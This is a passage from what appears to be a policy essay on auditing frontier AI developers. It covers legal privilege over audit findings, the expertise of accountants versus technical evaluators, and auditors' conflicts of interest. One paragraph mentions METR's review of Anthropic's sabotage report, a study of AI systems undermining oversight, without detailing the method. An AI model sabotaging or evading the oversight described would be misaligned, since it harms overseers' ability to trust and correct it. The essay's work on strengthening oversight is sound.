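Cooley advises developers to consider legal privilege, which lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. Privilege might cover a practice audit ordered by the company's lawyers, but it would not hide an audit report that the law requires the company to publish. A company may lose the privilege if it shows privileged documents to an independent auditor, though a separate protection for material prepared for a lawsuit can survive. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that Dow Chemical had not given up this protection by sharing such material with its auditor, Deloitte. The bill's access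 clauses do not mention privileged documents, so an AI auditor and a developer could easily end up in court over them.

In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it an outside firm's report on a data breach. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on more than 60 interviews and reports that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and restricted who inside the company could read their conclusions. This protected companies in court but made it harder for them to fix their security. AI developers could respond to audits in the same way, by having lawyers supervise the most worrying tests and keeping the results from the engineers who need them.

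A legislature could reduce this danger by barring plaintiffs from using an audit finding if the developer had fixed the problem promptly. American courts already have a similar rule that plaintiffs generally can't use repairs made after an accident to prove that the owner was negligent. But people harmed before the repair might lose their best evidence.

### Accountants and AI specialists

Desai writes that assurance professionals have experience assessing governance, internal controls and evidence, while technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them. She thinks an AI audit needs both kinds of expertise, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

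METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report supports her. METR asked a question about training that led Anthropic to correct its report, and an accountant without technical advice would probably not have known to ask it. But METR published before finishing its planned employee interviews, and an accountant would have been more likely to postpone the opinion or state that the evidence was insufficient.

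Both groups also stand to gain from the rules they favour. Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and she recommends minimum qualifications, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. Her firm is already used to such requirements, while a small group of AI researchers might find them expensive. Technical evaluators benefit if laws emphasise deep access and knowledge of models. Goodfire sells technology for studying models, and AI developers are natural customers. METR is a nonprofit, but its influence and its appeal to donors depend partly on developers continuing to give it access.

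Many of the people qualified to examine a frontier developer have worked for one. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, led policy research at OpenAI before he launched AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits and endorsed the Illinois bill (*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026)). A ban on former employees would exclude many qualified auditors. Financial auditing has a narrower rule for moves in the other direction. If a member of the audit team takes a senior financial job at a listed client, the firm generally cannot audit that client for a year. A rule for AI audits could apply in both directions and also cover unsold shares, since a former employee with $2 million of stock in a developer has a financial reason to want its next model to pass.
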